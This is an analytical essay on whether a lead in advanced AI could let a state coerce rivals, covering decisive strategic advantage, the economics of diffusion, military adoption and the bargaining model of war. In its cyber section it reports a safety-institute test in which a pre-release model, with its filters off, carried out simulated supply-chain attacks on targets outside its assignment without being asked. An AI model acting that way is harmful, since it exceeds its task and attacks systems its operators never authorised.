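# Can a Lead in AI Be Turned into Political Control? Bargaining, Coercion and the Race for Transformative AI

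## What it would mean to turn an AI lead into an imposed outcome

An AI lead is the gap in AI capability between the leading state and its nearest rival. Analysts express it as a difference in test performance or as the number of months the rival would need to reach the leader's present level. In most writing on the subject, the leader is the United States and the rival is China. The gap attracts attention because many people expect AI to become transformative, that is, able to change economic and military power as much as the industrial revolution did. They usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most tasks that humans do, or superintelligence, which would far exceed humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

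Those who want a state to race towards such systems often assume that the winner could make its rivals accept political terms. This assumption has reached official advice to the US Congress, whose US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in 2024 a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, observes that participants in the debate usually argue about whether racing is the best policy and take for granted that AI could deliver dominance.

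### The claim in its strongest forms

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage is relative to its setting, so a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient now. It also says that domination may be much harder to achieve than the ability to threaten destruction, since the dominant party may also have to be safe from every present and future attack. Bostrom's definition doesn't specify how the advantage would lead to domination, so rivals might surrender, lose a war or fall behind.

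Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, described one way a state could use an AI lead to impose an outcome in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that a state with superintelligence would have the equivalent of billions of automated scientists and engineers, and could use them to complete a century of weapons development in less than ten years. His example of a smaller gap is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and ample time to dig in. The US-led coalition, which he credits with a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, finished the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 dead, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. He argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could produce an equally lopsided war. He expects the advantage to be enough even for a disarming strike,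 an attack that destroys or disables all of a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them.

His best-known claim, that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, depends on a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and build better successors at a growing speed. A few months would then separate systems of roughly human ability from substantially superhuman ones. He suggests that having the first superintelligences might be decisive even before the leader had deployed them widely, because they could shut down an opposing military by hacking, or direct a limited number of drones to threaten every opposing leader with death.

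The political part of Aschenbrenner's argument is much shorter. Once it is clear that the United States will win, he writes, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept a nonproliferation regime and safety norms in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that the United States would leave their internal affairs alone. He thinks they would agree because "their only option is to come to the table." His argument that military superiority would lead to a political settlement depends on that claim. His precedent is the nuclear nonproliferation regime, which offered help with civilian nuclear technology and was backed by American military power.

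Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave inducements a larger role. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI. The coalition would combine "robust military superiority", as Mateusz quotes the plan, with an offer to share the benefits of AI with a widening group of countries in exchange for their support of its strategy to promote democracy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the result he hoped for, an "eternal 1991" in which democracies keep the upper hand they held at the end of the Cold War.

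In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei writes that a nation three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The coalition he proposes is nonetheless a fairly modest political instrument. Each member keeps full authority over its own affairs. The coalition grows because membership becomes more attractive and exclusion a greater disadvantage, partly because members share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. Amodei hopes that the whole world will eventually join. If some regimes remain committed to repression, the aim is to contain and outcompete them, and he does not claim that they would submit.

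Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, consider the same prospect from the viewpoint of the states that fear being left behind. They distinguish two kinds of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, for example with a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's critical infrastructure. "Strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance and let the leader decide its rivals' fate. They compare a sole possessor of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. States that foresee such an outcome may attack the leading AI project to prevent it. This argument assumes less than Aschenbrenner's, because rivals need only believe that domination is possible to act on their fear of it.

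Several scholars of international security doubt that technological supremacy would bring political supremacy. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) accepts that AGI would bring real military advantages, though he thinks they are easy to overstate. He points out that the United States did not lack military capacity when it failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq. He suggests that AGI might even make that task harder, because people who suspect that every friendly message is machine-made propaganda may rally against the occupier. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and the former White House official Nikita Lalwani make a similar case in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy notes that the United States lost to both Vietnam and the Taliban despite its unquestioned technological dominance. In all these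 cases, a distant power was trying to remake a country's government, which is about the hardest thing one state can ask of another, so they are weaker evidence about smaller demands. The technological gap was also narrower than the one Aschenbrenner imagines. Winter-Levy accepts that if AI did undermine nuclear deterrence, the state that had it could become unrivalled in its ability to coerce.

### Power, force and threats

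Part of the disagreement arises because "power" can mean either a stock of resources, such as soldiers, factories, money or AI chips, or influence over what others do. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the second meaning its standard form in 1957, writing that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. David Baldwin, who applied this idea to international relations, insisted that a claim about power should specify who is being influenced and on what issue, because resources that work on one issue may be useless on another. For example, according to Winter-Levy, the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea but very limited ability to make it act against its will on matters it cares about. A large AI lead is by definition power in the first sense, but whether it also gives influence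 over others has to be established issue by issue.

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two ways a state can use its resources to produce an outcome. With brute force, it takes or destroys something without needing the other side's agreement. With coercion, it threatens to hurt the other side unless that side complies, so success depends on the target's choice. The Gulf War involved both. The United Nations Security Council gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave Kuwait. Iraq stayed, and the coalition then drove its army out. The coalition already had the technological lead that Aschenbrenner describes when the threat failed. Iraq's government may have misjudged how one-sided the fighting would be, and a state facing superintelligence might not make that mistake. The war's casualty figures cannot settle either point, because both depend on what the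 target believes.

Aschenbrenner's scenarios include both brute force, such as using drones to sabotage a rival's missiles, and coercion, such as using drones to threaten to kill its leaders. The threat achieves nothing political unless the leaders give in.

Coercion in turn has two forms. Deterrence aims to stop a state from doing something it has not yet done, as when the United States warns China against invading Taiwan. The target can comply by doing nothing, without admitting that the warning had any effect. Compellence, a term Schelling coined, aims to make a state give something up or change what it is already doing. A demand that China close its largest AI data centres would be compellence. To comply, China would have to act, probably by a deadline and in view of its own public. Schelling thought compellence was generally harder than deterrence, and most of what advocates of an AI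 lead hope to obtain from rivals would require compellence.

A coercive threat also contains a promise, called assurance, that a target that complies will be spared both the punishment and further demands. Schelling argued that "comply or suffer" gives the target a reason to comply only if complying really does spare it the suffering. A robber who plainly intends to shoot either way gives his victim no reason to hand over the wallet. In Aschenbrenner's proposed deal, the assurance is the guarantee of noninterference, so the deal is worth as much to China as that guarantee is.

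Resolve is how much loss and risk a state will accept over a given issue. The weaker side often has more of it because the quarrel is about its own territory or government. In Winter-Levy's account, contests between nuclear-armed states depend less on the balance of power than on a "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more and will take the greater risk. His example is Russia. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, yet the United States loses its leverage on the issues that matter most to Moscow, where Russia can threaten steps that raise the risk of nuclear war.

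### What the leader might ask for

Whether an AI lead brings compliance depends heavily on what the leader wants, because resolve depends on the issue. The demands below are ordered roughly by how much the state that receives them would lose by complying, from least to most.

| Demand | What the rival gives up | What force alone could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Trade concession | Income or market share | Little; the rival has to sign and keep performing |
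| Common rules for AI | Some freedom to develop and export AI | Little; monitoring needs cooperation |
| Territorial settlement | Land, or a claim to land | Seizure or defence of the ground, though not recognition of the new border |
| Halt to the AI programme | The means of catching up | Destruction of data centres, though not of the knowledge needed to rebuild them |
| Change of regime | The rulers' hold on office, perhaps their lives | Removal of the government, though not a stable successor |

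The order is only approximate. A government that has staked its legitimacy on a piece of territory may defend it as fiercely as its own survival. A halt to an AI programme is unusual because it might look like a technical restriction and do little harm at first, yet it would take away the rival's chance of becoming strong enough to refuse the next demand. Bargaining theorists call it a commitment problem when a deal fails because one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it, and demanding a halt almost inevitably creates that condition.

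Advocates have different degrees of control in mind. Anthropic's paper on AI leadership refers to rules and norms that will help determine whose security AI protects and whose interests it serves. A leader could shape many such rules through its markets and technical standards without forcing anyone to surrender. Aschenbrenner's deal also centres on common rules, although an effective nonproliferation regime might require a rival to stop well short of superintelligence. According to Amadori and colleagues, a state with a decisive strategic advantage could go further and use threats or war to stop all other AI programmes, which would make its dominance permanent. The most extreme outcome, the end of a rival regime, comes up less often. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that Amodei, in another essay, favoured using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which suggests weakening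 a regime and perhaps bringing it down.

A rival can also lose its standing without anyone making demands or imposing terms on it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, counts China as "near-totally disempowered" if the Communist Party has lost power entirely or the country is no longer a great power. The second could follow from growth alone. If the leader's economy expanded by tens of percent a year, as Aschenbrenner thinks plausible, a state outside the boom would shrink in relative terms within a decade while keeping its government, borders and weapons.

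### Certain success and cheap success

The phrase "decisive strategic advantage" also leaves unclear how much a state would lose in achieving its objectives. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reserves it for a position in which a state has a negligible chance of failing to achieve its objectives against any adversary. He uses "overwhelming strategic advantage" for a position in which the state can achieve them with negligible loss to itself. The United States could have the first without the second if it were certain to prevail over China but still had to divert resources from its own economic boom and forgo the gains from trade. If some Chinese nuclear weapons had survived, it would also risk losing cities.

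Many statements of the claim do not distinguish the capacity to destroy a people from the capacity to govern their choices. Amadori and colleagues describe believers in dominance as expecting the leader to neutralise its adversaries quickly, with little or no loss to itself. They call this decisive strategic advantage. Mateusz adds the condition that doing so be morally acceptable, and gives the example of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants live with stone-age tools and have met attempts at contact with violence. Any modern state could destroy them, but none has found an acceptable way to make them cooperate. The example is a weak guide to great-power politics, as Mateusz partly concedes, because outsiders have so little to gain there, but it does show that a state can have the first capacity without the second.

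Some lesser advantages fall below both of Delaney's categories. In one case Mateusz describes, the United States would win a war against a large rival coalition but suffer sizeable losses. In another, it would have a privileged position in negotiations but still have to compromise. Delaney notes that no threshold marks when superintelligence arrives and supremacy begins. Supremacy depends on the size of the gap, and if China's systems stayed nearly as good as America's, China would probably not be disempowered.

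The losses a leading state would suffer in winning a war affect which demands it can credibly back with force. A state may accept heavy losses to avert a threat to its survival, but it is unlikely to accept them for better tariff terms. So if the leader could win only with heavy losses, the target can doubt that it would fight over a small demand. Large demands are more plausibly worth a war to the leader, but the target will also resist them hardest. Only an overwhelming advantage would remove the doubt about small demands, and even then the leader could not count on obedience after it had won.

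### From lead to control

Amadori and colleagues reconstruct the case for dominance in three steps. First, AI takes over AI research, so a small lead widens until no rival can close it. Second, the leader uses its AI to develop new weapons and vastly increase production. Third, it uses the resulting advantage to neutralise its opponents. The first two steps concern technology and industry. The third contains nearly all the politics, and parts of it can fail separately. The argument with its political steps written out is as follows.

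1. From better AI to usable strength: the leader gets its AI into weapons, factories and armed forces before the rival adapts or catches up.
2. From strength to demands: both sides expect the leader to do better in a fight than before, so the leader can reasonably ask for more than it could previously obtain.
3. From demands to compliance: the rival believes both the threat and the assurance, and prefers giving way to holding out.
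4. From compliance or victory to lasting control: the settlement survives after the immediate pressure has eased, including any attempt by the rival to rebuild.

If a rival refuses its demands, the leader can try to skip the third step by brute force. It must then win the war, and it still faces the fourth step with a population that has just been its enemy. Two further conditions apply whichever route it takes. The rival must not wreck the leader's AI programme while the lead is still maturing, and the leader must either remove the threat of nuclear retaliation or keep its demands small enough that a rival would not carry out that threat.

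## From better AI to usable military and economic strength

### How large the lead is now

Analysts disagree about the size of the American lead over China, partly because they measure it in different units. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single index of capability. Since 2023 every model at the top of that index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by between four and 14 months, with an average of seven. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave a similar estimate of six to nine months in June 2026, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The same article cites Stanford's AI Index, which suggests that Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage in quality.

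Estimates from the autumn of 2026 diverge further. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports that on 5 October Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 per cent, down from about 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. Bloomberg Intelligence used LiveBench, a collection of questions and tasks on which the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. By late autumn, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* described a widening gap. On an index run by the company Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The article put the Chinese lag at three to six months and suggested that it might grow to nine, partly because Washington had made it harder for Chinese firms to rent advanced chips elsewhere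 in Asia. American companies had also tightened their defences against distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one.

Some of the disagreement comes from the scales. When both models score above 80 out of 100, a small difference in points can hide a larger difference in reliability. On LiveBench, for example, DeepSeek's model lost about 14 per cent more marks than Anthropic's. Artificial Analysis had also changed its method shortly before the late-autumn comparison and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, which may explain part of the apparent widening.

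The choice of tests also affects how models compare. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) counted the results that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published for its own Kimi K3. The model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks but Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* explains that many AI companies buy training data aimed at the benchmarks where they are behind. It describes the published scores of GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, as genuine but says the model is probably good at a narrower range of things than its American competitors. Public rankings also leave out systems that companies haven't released.

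Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, but this figure compares open with closed models, not one country with another. It matters militarily because it shows roughly how soon any state with enough chips can run a system as good as today's best.

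The gap in hardware is proportionally much wider. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing performance in GPU clusters, the groups of chips that train and run AI models, and China had 15 per cent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier with less computing power. But the leader can also use its extra chips to run more copies of its models, an advantage that test scores don't measure.

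### When an economic lead grows or fades

A lead of a few months would matter much more if it grew. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, built a mathematical model for the research organisation RAND to work out when such a lead would grow. The model assumes that AI can do any work a human can, and it tracks four gaps between a leading economy and a follower.

| Gap | What it measures | What widens it | What narrows it |
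|---|---|---|---|
| Technology quality | How productive each unit of labour is, human or artificial | Experience from wide use of AI; in some runs, AI that speeds up AI research | The spread of knowledge to the follower |
| Deployment | How much of the economy's work AI does | Better AI, which is cheaper and more reliable to use | Imitation, saturated markets, shortages of hardware |
| Hardware | Capacity to run AI | Income that the leader reinvests in chips and data centres | The follower's own investment, transfer of technology |
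| Capital | Other productive assets, such as buildings and machines | Investment that follows higher income | A shrinking gap in income |

The effects of gaps in quality and deployment multiply. If better technology makes each unit of labour twice as productive and wider deployment doubles the leader's labour, its workforce of humans and machines produces four times as much.

Whether a lead lasts depends on how strongly the technology and deployment gaps widen each other compared with how quickly they close on their own. Let *a* be the yearly rate at which the technology gap closes on its own, and *b* the same rate for the deployment gap. Let *c* be how strongly wider deployment improves technology, and *d* how strongly better technology increases deployment. As long as hardware is plentiful, the lead grows if *c* × *d* is greater than *a* × *b*. For example, a gap that closes at a rate of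 0.14 a year halves in about five years. If both gaps would close at that rate on their own, the lead still grows if *c* and *d* both exceed 0.14. Sytsma calls this loop a flywheel, and it can produce lasting dominance even if no AI system improves itself.

A shortage of chips or electricity interrupts the flywheel, because the leader can't run all the AI it would like to. But the shortage can later protect the leader if it reinvests its higher income in data centres. It then gets more AI into use and learns more from it, while the follower is too poor to keep up. Slow investment in other kinds of capital mostly just delays the widening of the income gap.

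The case for a runaway lead rests on the intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner expects from automated AI research. Sytsma draws on Eth and Davidson (2025), who estimate that better software doubles what a given amount of computing power can achieve about every six months, and that automating research could make this progress three to six times as fast. Sytsma then assumes that only the leader has automated researchers, that half of the software progress matters to the economy, and that a quarter of the extra speed remains an advantage after the follower has copied what it can. On these assumptions, the technology gap could widen faster as it grows, with a feedback rate of about 0.5 a year. If nothing else affected the gap, a twofold advantage in quality would become fourfold in 17 months and sixteenfold after another 17.

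Much depends on the assumption that a quarter of the extra speed survives copying, but there is little evidence for it. If the follower automated its own research a few months later, both sides would be accelerating and the follower might remain only a few months behind, though Aschenbrenner thinks even that lead could be decisive. Research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. This favours the side with more computing power, but it could also slow the whole process if the artificial researchers had to wait for results.

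Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values and head starts of three to 24 months. The lead faded in about a fifth of the runs. In about half of all runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96 per cent of those runs included self-reinforcing AI research. In the remaining runs, the lead kept growing, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer than the follower.

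These shares depend heavily on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the values, so they are not probabilities. Positive values, which mean that AI research reinforces itself, make up more than 60 per cent of the range for the technology gap's own feedback. Because *c* and *d* have no historical precedent, Sytsma used the full range from 0 to 1 for each. At the midpoints of those ranges *c* × *d* is 0.25, more than double the highest value that *a* × *b* can take, so the lead grows in a typical draw as long as hardware is plentiful. The model also keeps its rates constant. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, some of the endlessly growing gaps would instead settle at a large but finite size.

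A longer head start made extreme gaps more common, but it hardly changed how often the lead faded. Even where AI research reinforced itself, the runs that reached a hundredfold gap took about ten years on average. Aschenbrenner expects military superiority much sooner, so for his argument to work, better AI must improve weapons directly and not only through economic growth.

The cause of the gap also affects what a follower can do about it. In Sytsma's tests, once the leader was five times richer, the follower began a strong programme to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware. This prevented the hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without self-reinforcing research, but in only 12 per cent of the cases with it.

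Sytsma explicitly does not claim that an economic advantage of this kind would let the leader coerce anyone, and North Korea already resists opponents with an even larger economic advantage.

### Adopting AI in economies and armed forces

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding considers deployment the most important of Sytsma's four gaps. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity change the balance of power mainly by raising productivity across the economy, which takes decades. Before the First World War, Germany led in important parts of the chemical industry, but the United States was better at spreading new machinery and production methods through many industries, partly because it trained a broad base of ordinary engineers, and it became the leading economic power. If AI follows this pattern, a country with the best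 models could gain less than one whose firms and public offices make better use of slightly worse models.

AI might spread faster than earlier technologies. People had to redesign factories to make use of electricity, whereas an AGI could plan the reorganisation itself and then do much of the new work. But someone would still have to give it access, money and authority, and people whose jobs or budgets were at stake could resist.

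China may be better placed in deployment than in the quality of its models. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a loop much like Sytsma's flywheel. Chinese companies publish their models and charge far less than their competitors, which attracts users and developers, whose work then improves the models. Developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This popularity is only an indirect sign of economic strength, because a foreign company that uses a Chinese model raises its own productivity and not necessarily China's.

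Armed forces also have difficulty adopting new technology. Michael Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), explains the spread of military innovations by how much money a state needs to acquire them and how much it must change its organisation to use them well. The British navy pioneered the aircraft carrier but used it largely to support its battleships. The United States and Japan later got more out of carriers because they developed new ways of fighting with them. In AI, private companies pay for most development and many publish their models, so rivals can acquire capable systems cheaply. The organisational changes are much harder to copy, but they are also hard for the leader to make, and the country with the best models may not have the most adaptable army.

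Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, emphasises that AI is not a military capability in itself. Citing Horowitz, she compares it to electricity, which makes other things work, rather than to nuclear weapons. She also cites Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who expect AI to help armed forces most with planning, logistics and administration and doubt that it can replace human judgement in the confusion of war. Lonergan mostly analyses current technology, so her argument doesn't rule out a superintelligence with better judgement than any officer. But she points out that forecasts of sudden military dominance tend to assume that armed forces would integrate such a system as soon as it was developed. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* criticises American policy for a related mistake, treating AGI as a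 single decisive race like the one for the atomic bomb.

*Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), likewise concludes that AGI would not automatically lead to geopolitical dominance. It examines how either the United States or China might gain or lose influence as AGI develops, which leaves open the possibility that the leading country ends up weaker in some respects.

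### What better decisions and faster decisions can achieve in war

After an army adopts a technology, its success still depends on how both sides fight. Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that since the First World War, armies have been able to survive very heavy firepower by dispersing, using cover, coordinating infantry with tanks and artillery, and keeping reserves behind the front. In his account, better weapons do the most damage to armies that fail to do these things.

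Biddle's earlier work on the Gulf War applies this idea to the case Aschenbrenner uses to show what a technological lead can do. Many Iraqi units placed their armoured vehicles behind piles of sand, which hid them poorly and didn't stop American shells. They also failed to post scouts who could warn of an attack. American Marines with older tanks also won with light losses. Biddle concludes that the coalition's technology was so effective because the Iraqis made serious mistakes. The 100-hour ground war is therefore weak evidence of what a similar lead would achieve against a skilled army.

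Weisiger thinks AGI would gain only a limited advantage against such defences by making better decisions than human commanders, because competent opponents avoid being predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random loses only a third of the rounds on average, however clever the opponent is. Weisiger argues that even a perfect intelligence would similarly lose a significant share of its battles, and would suffer losses in those it won. He gives the example of Germany's conquest of France in 1940. The Germans deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come, but if French and British generals had realised sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. An AGI might have identified the best gamble available to Germany, but the plan could still have failed. A newly deployed military AGI might also have blind spots that an enemy could find and exploit.

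This argument is strongest when the two sides have similar weapons. Choosing at random protects a player only if some moves have a reasonable chance of working. Unpredictability would achieve very little against a leader whose weapons defeated every known defence. Weisiger's point therefore applies more to an AI general commanding existing forces than to Aschenbrenner's billions of AI scientists and engineers, who would be inventing new weapons.

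Weisiger's argument about speed deals more directly with new weapons. He accepts that drone swarms that act faster than humans can react, or sensors that reveal everything on a battlefield, might undo the defensive methods Biddle describes. But a weapon that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target. In Ukraine, both armies have answered drones with electronic jamming and simple netting. Modern firepower also destroys equipment quickly, so an army that relied on AI would constantly need replacements, and its rate of resupply would limit what it gained from speed. Weisiger expects AI to help well-supplied defenders too. Lonergan mentions deception as another countermeasure, citing Edward Geist's suggestion that AI could make it more effective and so leave commanders with a less reliable picture of the battlefield.

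The war in Ukraine is only a partial test of this view, because both armies can obtain similar technology and learn from each other within months. An army facing weapons it did not understand might take much longer to respond. Weisiger himself expects AI to widen the gap between advanced armies and those unprepared for modern war. The leader would gain less against an advanced military such as that of China, the rival most advocates of racing have in mind.

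### Cyber operations

Cyber operations are the hardest case for the doubters because they avoid many of these delays. A state can prepare a cyberattack in secret, without building a new factory, and use it against many targets at once. Weisiger calls cyber operations the most plausible area in which AGI could significantly outperform humans. Analysts at JPMorganChase wrote that Anthropic's Mythos model had identified vulnerabilities that the best human experts had missed, and that this ability could widen the gap between states "overnight".

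The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has reported a sharp rise in what they can do. In September 2026 the technology site The Next Web described the institute's test of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's filters against harmful cyber requests switched off. The model carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or suppliers they rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

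These figures are evidence that a model can complete a complex attack without a human directing each step. They don't show how often it would succeed against a military network, because the institute ran the whole exercise in simulation. Defenders of a real network may notice an intruder, disconnect machines and change their systems during the attack. The percentages reflect the models' inclination to attack as well as their ability, since nobody had asked them to attack and the targets were outside their assignment. A state that ordered such an attack might get a higher success rate in the same simulation.

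Weisiger draws his evidence about defended targets from the war in Ukraine. Russia has had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal there, and its attacks have had real effects, but they haven't disabled Ukrainian society. He adds that an AGI would have no reliable way into air-gapped systems, which are physically separate from outside networks. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, did reach isolated computers at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, probably on removable drives, and damaged centrifuges there. It set Iran's programme back without ending it. An attack on nuclear forces would have to succeed far more completely, and the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI could make that possible, according to the editors' summary of his view in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

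Russia's record may be a poor guide to what a much better attacker could do. Civilian targets such as power companies and hospitals are also often easier to reach than military ones. A state with a large lead in cyber capability could probably do serious damage before its rivals repaired their systems. It is less clear how long the opportunity would last. Lonergan notes that AI also helps defenders find and fix weaknesses faster, and the JPMorganChase analysts expect China to develop technology comparable to Mythos.

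### Fielding new capability before rivals adapt

Whether a lead in AI becomes a lead in strength depends mainly on how fast the leader puts new capability into use compared with how fast its rivals copy or counter it. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead in models and needs 24 months to turn a new model into a working weapon. A rival that also needs 24 months will have the same weapon seven months after the leader. A rival that needs only 15 months will have it two months before. But if AI helps the leader finish in 12 months while its rival still takes 24, the leader will have the weapon to itself for 19 months. A cheap countermeasure, like the netting in Ukraine, could end the advantage earlier.

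Building physical capability usually takes longer than the present lead in AI models would last. Sytsma calibrates the RAND model with construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a semiconductor plant and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. Even the shortest of these is longer than the largest Chinese lag since 2023, which Epoch AI puts at 14 months. A steady lead of several months could therefore give the leader a temporary advantage in software, including cyber weapons, but a rival would have comparable models before the leader could rebuild its armed forces around them.

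The leader could escape this limit if automated research widened its lead and AI also shortened the time needed to test and manufacture weapons. Faster research alone would leave the leader with designs it couldn't yet produce in quantity. If only manufacturing became faster, a rival with similar models could speed up its own factories a few months later. Aschenbrenner expects both changes, but his fastest scenarios need relatively little manufacturing because they rely on hacking and a limited number of drones.

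## How relative strength sets the terms of a bargain

A state that has turned its AI lead into military strength still has to decide what to demand, and its rival has to decide whether to give way. Political scientists usually analyse both decisions with the bargaining model of war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the puzzle of why wars happen at all, since fighting harms both sides and two rational governments should be able to find a settlement they both prefer. The model treats war as a failure to reach such a settlement. IGCC (2025), a research institute of the University of California, describes an older view in which states fought because victory was worth more than the losses it required.

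### The settlements that both sides prefer to war

Suppose a target holds something worth 1 that a coercer wants, such as a piece of territory. The two can divide it in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes everything, and the coercer wins with probability *p*. War also inflicts losses of *c* on the coercer and *k* on the target, measured in the same units. The coercer's expected payoff from war is therefore *p* − *c*, and the target's is 1 − *p* − *k*.

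A settlement gives the coercer a share *x* and leaves the target 1 − *x*. The coercer prefers this to war if *x* is greater than *p* − *c*. The target prefers it if 1 − *x* is greater than 1 − *p* − *k*, that is, if *x* is less than *p* + *k*. Both sides therefore prefer any share between *p* − *c* and *p* + *k*, the bargaining range, to fighting. The width of this range, *c* + *k*, is what the two sides save by avoiding war. In Fearon's example, two players divide $100, but each can instead pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both gain from any split between $31 and $69.

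The costs are relative to how much a side values the good, so they also reflect its resolve. The same bombing campaign means a smaller *k* for a government defending its survival than for one defending a fishing ground.

If the coercer knows all these numbers and can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, it asks for *p* + *k*, the most the target would give up, and the target accepts. Suppose *c* and *k* are both 0.2. When *p* is 0.5, the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7 and the coercer gets 0.7. If its chance of winning rises to 0.7 and both sides know it, the range runs from 0.5 to 0.9 and the coercer gets 0.9. The target gives up more without fighting, because war would leave it no better off. If the target could make counteroffers, it would keep more of what the two sides save by avoiding war, but the range would move in the same way.

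This reasoning applies to a change in strength that has already happened. But a rival that expects to grow even weaker may have a reason to fight now, because the rising state can't commit to making modest demands later. The threat must also be worth carrying out. If *c* is greater than *p*, the coercer would rather leave the target alone than go to war.

### What to demand from a target of unknown resolve

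In practice the coercer rarely knows *k*. Suppose it knows only that *k* lies between 0 and some maximum *K*, with every value equally likely. It demands *p* + *d*, where *d* is whatever it asks for beyond *p*. The target refuses if *k* is less than *d*, so the chance of refusal is *d*/*K*. The coercer's expected result is

(1 − *d*/*K*) × (*p* + *d*) + (*d*/*K*) × (*p* − *c*).

The coercer's expected payoff is the value of the settlement multiplied by the chance of getting it, plus the value of war multiplied by the chance of having to fight. Asking for slightly more brings a gain if the target accepts, but it also makes refusal more likely, and a refusal leaves the coercer worse off by *d* + *c*, the difference between the settlement and war. The gain and the risk balance when 1 − *d*/*K* equals (*d* + *c*)/*K*, which gives *d* = (*K* − *c*)/2. The best demand is *p* + (*K* − *c*)/2, and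 the target refuses it with probability (1 − *c*/*K*)/2.

If *c* is greater than *K*, war is too damaging to risk, so the coercer demands only *p*, which every target accepts. The demand can't exceed the whole good.

| Situation | *p* | *c* | *K* | Best demand | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 25% |
| Coercer more likely to win | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 25% |
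| War cheaper for the coercer | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.675 | about 44% |
| War cheaper for both | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 25% |
| Coercer almost certain to win | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 12.5% |

Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 leaves the chance of refusal at 25 per cent because the coercer uses all its extra strength to ask for more. Cutting the coercer's own costs to 0.05 makes refusal more likely, because a refusal now hurts it less and so it risks asking for more.

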